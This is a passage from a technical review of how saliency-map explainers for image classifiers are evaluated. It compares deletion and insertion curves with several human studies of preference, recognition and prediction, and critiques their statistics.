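Tomsett and colleagues give confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling images from the original set with replacement and recalculating the result. The same method can show how often an explainer keeps its place in the ranking, without further passes through the model, because the scores for each image already exist. But resampling one dataset can't show whether the ranking would hold on another.

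## Whether the curves agree with people

An explainer can rank first on every dataset and still produce maps that people dislike or can't use. Several experiments have compared automatic scores with people's responses, and how well the two agree depends heavily on the task people were given.

### Preference, recognition and prediction

Researchers can ask people which map they prefer, test whether they recognise the object from the marked pixels, or test whether the map helps them predict or correct the model. These measures can favour different maps. For example, the wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on snow. People might prefer a map that marks the wolf's face and recognise the animal more easily from it, but a map that marks the snow behind the wolf could better help them predict or correct the model.

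| Test | Expected result for the snow map | Expected result for the face map |
|---|---|---|
| People rate the map | Low rating | High rating |
| People name the animal from the marked pixels | Mostly fail | Mostly succeed |
| People predict the classifier's answers on new photographs | Succeed once they notice the snow | Mostly fail |
| Deletion curve | Falls quickly | Falls slowly |

A sound deletion curve should favour the same map as the prediction task, but not necessarily the same map as ratings or recognition, which mainly measure plausibility. Disagreement with ratings or recognition is therefore weak evidence about whether a curve measures faithfulness. Results on the prediction task depend on faithfulness, but also on whether participants notice what the map marks and draw the right conclusion.

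### Recognising food and animals from a few pixels

*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) adapts an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. A program replaced the first player and uncovered pixels in the explainer's order, starting with the top 5%. A crowd worker then chose from the correct label, several wrong labels and "I don't know". If the worker didn't choose the correct label, the program showed more pixels. Plotting the workers' accuracy against the share of pixels shown gives an insertion curve with people in place of the network.

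Lu and colleagues used 300 photographs from Food101 and 950 from Animal95, which has 95 classes of animals. They applied four explainers of a ResNet50 and a random order to each photograph, giving 6,250 image-explainer pairs. They collected ten judgements for each pair, from about 3,200 workers in total. Grad-CAM had the largest area on both datasets, 0.64 for food and 0.75 for animals, compared with 0.33 and 0.35 for the random order.

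They compared the crowd's ranking with four automated tests that measure a network's accuracy. Two tests alter only the test images. One removes the top-ranked pixels, as in a deletion curve, and the other keeps only those pixels, as in an insertion curve. The other two tests retrain the network on altered images. One of these is a version of ROAR that tests the retrained network on intact images, whereas Hooker and colleagues altered the test images too. The table gives the ranks on Food101 and then on Animal95. The rank correlations with the crowd (ρ) are calculated from these ranks.

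| Test | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Plain gradients | Random | ρ, Food101 | ρ, Animal95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 5, 5 | | |
| Keep top pixels | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 2 | 5, 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Remove top pixels | 5, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Keep and retrain | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Remove and retrain | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

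No automated test reproduced the crowd's ranking on either dataset. Keeping the top pixels without retraining came closest, and removing them without retraining was furthest off. On Food101, the removal test ranked Grad-CAM below the random baseline. Lu and colleagues suggest that removing scattered pixels acts like noise added to fool the network, which fits scattered maps' advantage in other deletion tests.

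The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The random order came last in nearly every test, which raises ρ. Without it, only four explainers remain, and only a perfect match would be significant at the 5% level. The agreement between the crowd and the keep test is also expected, because both measure whether the top pixels are enough to recognise the object. Lu and colleagues treat the crowd's ranking as the ground truth for interpretability to humans. That is reasonable for recognition, but a map that correctly showed a classifier relying on snow in the background would do badly in this test.

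The ranking stayed the same on both datasets with an average of one judgement per pair instead of the ten collected. With an average of 0.3, the only change was that SmoothGrad and plain gradients swapped places on Animal95.

### Judging whether the network is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people a task closer to practical use. Participants saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's predicted label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. The main study had 161 qualified participants for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, which contains 120 breeds. Each participant judged 30 test images, and one group saw no explanation. The others saw one of four aids:

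- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for a region of limited size that maximises the network's confidence
- a map from a salient-object detector, which marks the most prominent object without using the classifier
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label

The table gives the participants' average accuracy on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered to fool the network.

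| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| EP | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were not significant. The salient-object map, a control, helped people about as much as the real explanations did, so this task can't show which map is faithful. On the dog images, participants who saw EP maps or similar training images did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation.

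Heat maps seemed to help on ordinary ImageNet photographs once the images were weighted to match the dataset. Accepting a label whenever the network's confidence was at least 0.55 gave 80.8% accuracy. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8%. But people who saw the salient-object map also improved, so part of the gain may come from directing attention to the object.

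Nguyen and colleagues then compared human accuracy with three automatic scores: the pointing game and two measures of overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for EP on ImageNet and both explainers on the dog images. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variance in accuracy.

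All three scores measure plausibility, so these results don't directly test deletion or insertion curves. They show that a map closer to the object is hardly more useful for checking the network's answer. Each comparison is also between images for a single explainer, so it can't show whether the scores would rank explainers in the same order as people's performance. Ranking only two explainers would have revealed little anyway.

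### Learning to predict the model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing whether a map teaches people how the model works. They recruited 1,150 participants, of whom 723 remained in the three experiments after screening. Each participant studied 15 images in three sessions of five, with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. After each session, they predicted the model's answers on seven new images without heat maps, so that a map could not give away the answer.

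The score for K training examples is the participants' accuracy relative to a group that saw no explanations:

$$Utility_K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a new image, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ is the prediction of a person trained on K images with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾ is the prediction of a person trained on the same images without explanations. The final score, Utility, summarises the three sessions. In the wolf experiment, people who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. This gives a Utility of 1.34.

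The three tasks test different uses of an explanation. In the first, a classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, a network separates two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. In the third, participants learn when an ImageNet classifier confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In the animal tasks, the classifier got half the examples wrong, so people couldn't do well just by recognising the animal. As a control, one group saw a map that marks visually prominent areas without using the model.

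| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Accuracy differed significantly between groups for wolves (F(7, 234) = 9.19, η² = 0.089) and leaves (F(7, 232) = 4.29, η² = 0.042), but not for foxes (F(7, 233) = 1.26). Here η² is the share of the variance in accuracy due to group differences. In a simple one-way analysis, the F values for wolves and leaves would imply larger shares, about 0.22 and 0.11, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. For wolves, participants were significantly more accurate with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no explanation. For leaves, the same was true of plain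 gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM was the most useful explainer for wolves but had the lowest score for foxes.

Colin and colleagues also computed the area under the deletion curve and found a weak, possibly negative relationship between faithfulness and Utility. On both the wolves and leaves datasets, some of the least useful explainers had some of the best deletion scores. They conclude that none of the faithfulness metrics appears to predict practical usefulness.

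The data can't rule out a moderate relationship between deletion scores and usefulness to people. Each task has only six explainers, and a linear correlation between six pairs of values must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. In the fox task, no explainer helped, so there was little usefulness to predict. The results do show that the best deletion score is a poor basis for choosing which map to show people.

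Map complexity predicted usefulness slightly better. Simpler maps, measured by compressed file size, were more useful for wolves, but the result for leaves was unclear. Colin and colleagues found that usefulness was more strongly related to how similar the marked regions of the two classes look. A heat map that marks the ears of both foxes shows a participant where to look, but not whether the length, shape or colour of the ears matters. This could explain why even a faithful map fails, although three tasks are too few to separate the effect of visual similarity from other differences between the tasks.

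### Three explainers and seven metrics

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested preference and prediction in the same experiment. The analyses cover 166 graduates in information or communication technology, who each saw maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class with their heat maps. They estimated how accurately a ResNet50 classified images from that class and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

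Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, but performance did. Estimates from the Grad-CAM group were off by 18.1 percentage points on average. The error was 2.2 points larger with guided backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME, and both differences were significant. Participants misjudged about 37% of the individual photographs with Grad-CAM, 39% with guided backpropagation and 40% with LIME, and only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so even the most useful maps gave people limited insight into the network.

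| Metric | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Sparseness (reported as lower is better) | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
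| Share of importance inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation has the best value on four of the seven metrics Kares and colleagues chose, although people did better with Grad-CAM. That count partly reflects their choice of metrics. Only the first three measure faithfulness, and their rankings differ. Grad-CAM is best on insertion, and guided backpropagation is worst.

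The direction of the sparseness score is also doubtful. In the usual definition, a higher value means a more concentrated map, and guided backpropagation's low entropy suggests that the same is true here. If so, guided backpropagation would have five wins instead of four.

Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from how the maps were displayed. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's lay over a faint one, and guided backpropagation's had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues showed the original photograph above every map to reduce this problem, but participants still had to match the map to the photograph in their heads.

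They also tested whether each metric was related to people's errors within each group. Lower deletion areas were associated with more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME. For guided backpropagation, estimates were about 0.9 points further from the truth for each 0.02 increase in deletion area. More importance inside the object's box was associated with more accurate estimates for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, but higher insertion areas were associated with less accurate estimates for LIME. Five of the 12 significant relationships were in the expected direction, and reversing the sparseness score would raise this to seven.

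The p-values from these significance tests are probably too small. All participants saw the same 12 classes, so each metric had only 12 different values within a group, however many people took part. Classes also differ in other ways, such as how confident the network is. The results therefore can't establish that a deletion area predicts how useful a map will be for a new class.

In both this experiment and that of Lu and colleagues, insertion and people's performance ranked Grad-CAM first, while deletion ranked guided backpropagation first. One likely reason is that both people and networks recognise Grad-CAM's connected regions more easily. If so, better agreement with people would reflect how compact the maps are, and not necessarily how faithful they are.

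### Opinion scores and the model's confidence

Engineers often judge image quality by the mean opinion score, the average of ratings from 1 to 5. Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, applied it to 900 heat maps of 300 photographs distorted by noise, blur or changes in brightness. The maps explained a ResNet50 and came from Grad-CAM and from FEM and MLFEM, which use the network's internal activity instead of gradients. Thirty-one people took part, and two were excluded as outliers. Rating all the maps took each person about five hours and 20 minutes.

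MLFEM had the highest average rating on correctly classified photographs (3.24, compared with 2.94 for FEM and 2.92 for Grad-CAM). Grad-CAM had the highest on misclassified photographs (2.09, compared with 1.96 for FEM and 1.93 for MLFEM).

Across all 900 maps, opinion scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with insertion areas and 0.44 with deletion areas. Yu and colleagues describe both as limited positive agreement. But they define a lower deletion area as better and don't mention reversing the sign, so the 0.44 correlation means that people tended to prefer maps with worse deletion scores.

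The model's confidence could produce both correlations. Suppose the model gives one photograph's correct label a probability of 0.9 and another's wrong label a probability of 0.3, and the curves have the same shape for both.

| Photograph | Starting probability | Insertion area | Deletion area | Opinion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Misclassified | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |

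The areas and the opinion score rise together, even though the explainer ranked the pixels equally well in both photographs. Dividing each curve by its starting probability, as IROF does, would remove the difference in area. Until someone repeats the comparison with curves divided this way, the 0.61 is weak evidence that insertion areas predict what people think of a map.

The instructions also influenced the ratings. For a misclassified photograph, participants had to rate a map as good if it marked pixels outside the correct object, and as bad if it marked the object. But a network can use the pixels of a dog and still predict the wrong breed, in which case a faithful map would mark the dog and receive a low rating.

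### PASTA

A program can also learn from human ratings to predict new ones. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues call their version PASTA in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (AAAI 2026). They collected 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images from four datasets. Five annotators answered each of six questions about an explanation. The first four were about whether it matched how they would explain the class, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand and whether people from different backgrounds could understand it. The last two were about how much the explanation changed when the image changed.

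The PASTA-score takes three steps for a heat map:

1. Lay the heat map over the photograph.
2. Pass the result through an existing network trained on images and text, which turns it into a list of numbers.
3. Add the class label and use a small trained network to predict the annotators' most common rating.

On images and explainers left out of training, the best version of PASTA had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.50 for the first question and 0.49 for the second. For the other four questions, the best correlations were about 0.22 to 0.25. A randomly chosen annotator's ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with the most common rating. That comparison favours the annotators, because each one's own rating helps determine the most common one, but the gap is too large for PASTA to replace them on a single map.

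PASTA doesn't run the explained model, so it takes little compute once trained, but it also can't measure faithfulness. If two classifiers give a photograph the same label for different reasons, PASTA scores a given map the same for both. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) also notes that PASTA covers only human judgments of explanations, and argues for combining it with a measure of how well an explanation fits the model.

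Kazmierczak and colleagues show what can happen when an explainer is designed only to please people. In RISE, they changed the weight of each random mask from the class probability to

$$w = \lambda S_{PASTA} + (1-\lambda) S_{prob}$$

where S_PASTA is the predicted human rating, S_prob is the class probability and λ sets the balance. In one example, moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 raised the PASTA-score from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut the faithfulness correlation from 0.098 to 0.033. In another, the PASTA-score rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed. They warn that λ = 1 ignores the model's behaviour and may give useless explanations.

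They also let PASTA choose the best-rated explainer for each image. The chosen explainers had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for the average explainer. They conclude that following people's preferences need not reduce faithfulness, but both values are so close to zero that they provide little evidence either way.

### Two readings of the mismatch

These experiments can be read as showing that curves can't replace user studies. Kares and colleagues conclude this about the metrics they tested, and the evidence supports it. A good insertion or deletion area doesn't show that an explainer helps doctors find errors or helps users predict a model's behavior. Showing that requires a test with those people on that task. One user study can't show that an explainer helps on every task either, since Grad-CAM helped with wolves but not with foxes, and people who only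 have to name a dish see its maps differently again.

Acting on this reading is easier than the usual complaints about cost suggest. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explainer on one task at about $50. Paying all the workers in Lu and colleagues' study would cost about $1,600 at the Amazon rate of 50 cents for 20 image-explainer pairs. Testing specialists costs more, and recruiting enough of them is harder. Nguyen and colleagues found only 11 machine-learning experts for their follow-up study.

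The other reading is that faithfulness and usefulness are different properties, so there is no reason to expect the rankings to match. A faithful map of a bad model should displease people because it shows the model using the wrong evidence. Colin and colleagues add that an explanation can be completely faithful and still be useless. For example, nobody could understand a list of all the network's weights. Elisha and colleagues argue that existing metrics also overlook which question the user wants answered, even though a map can be faithful for one question without helping with another.

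This reading supports only the claim that low ratings or poor recognition don't refute a faithfulness curve, not that the curve is right. By the same reasoning, agreement with people can't validate a curve, so the match that Vu and colleagues claim for c-Eval doesn't validate c-Eval's curve.

*ConEx* (2026) presents a more optimistic view. Its explainer had the best insertion and deletion areas on the CUB bird photographs and also did best in an evaluation of understandability. The paper presents this as support for the idea that faithfulness can make explanations easier to understand. The result shows that one explainer can do well on both measures, but only a comparison across many explainers could show that the areas predict understandability.

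The second reading explains the results for preference and recognition better than those for prediction. A faithful map that participants can read should help them predict the model. The wolf classifier is known to rely on the background, and several explainers helped people predict it much better. Yet some explainers that helped little had better deletion scores. Either their maps were accurate but too hard to read, or deletion ranked them too highly. Measuring how much of each map's importance falls on the snow and grass, and how well participants can describe what the map marks, would help distinguish these two possibilities.
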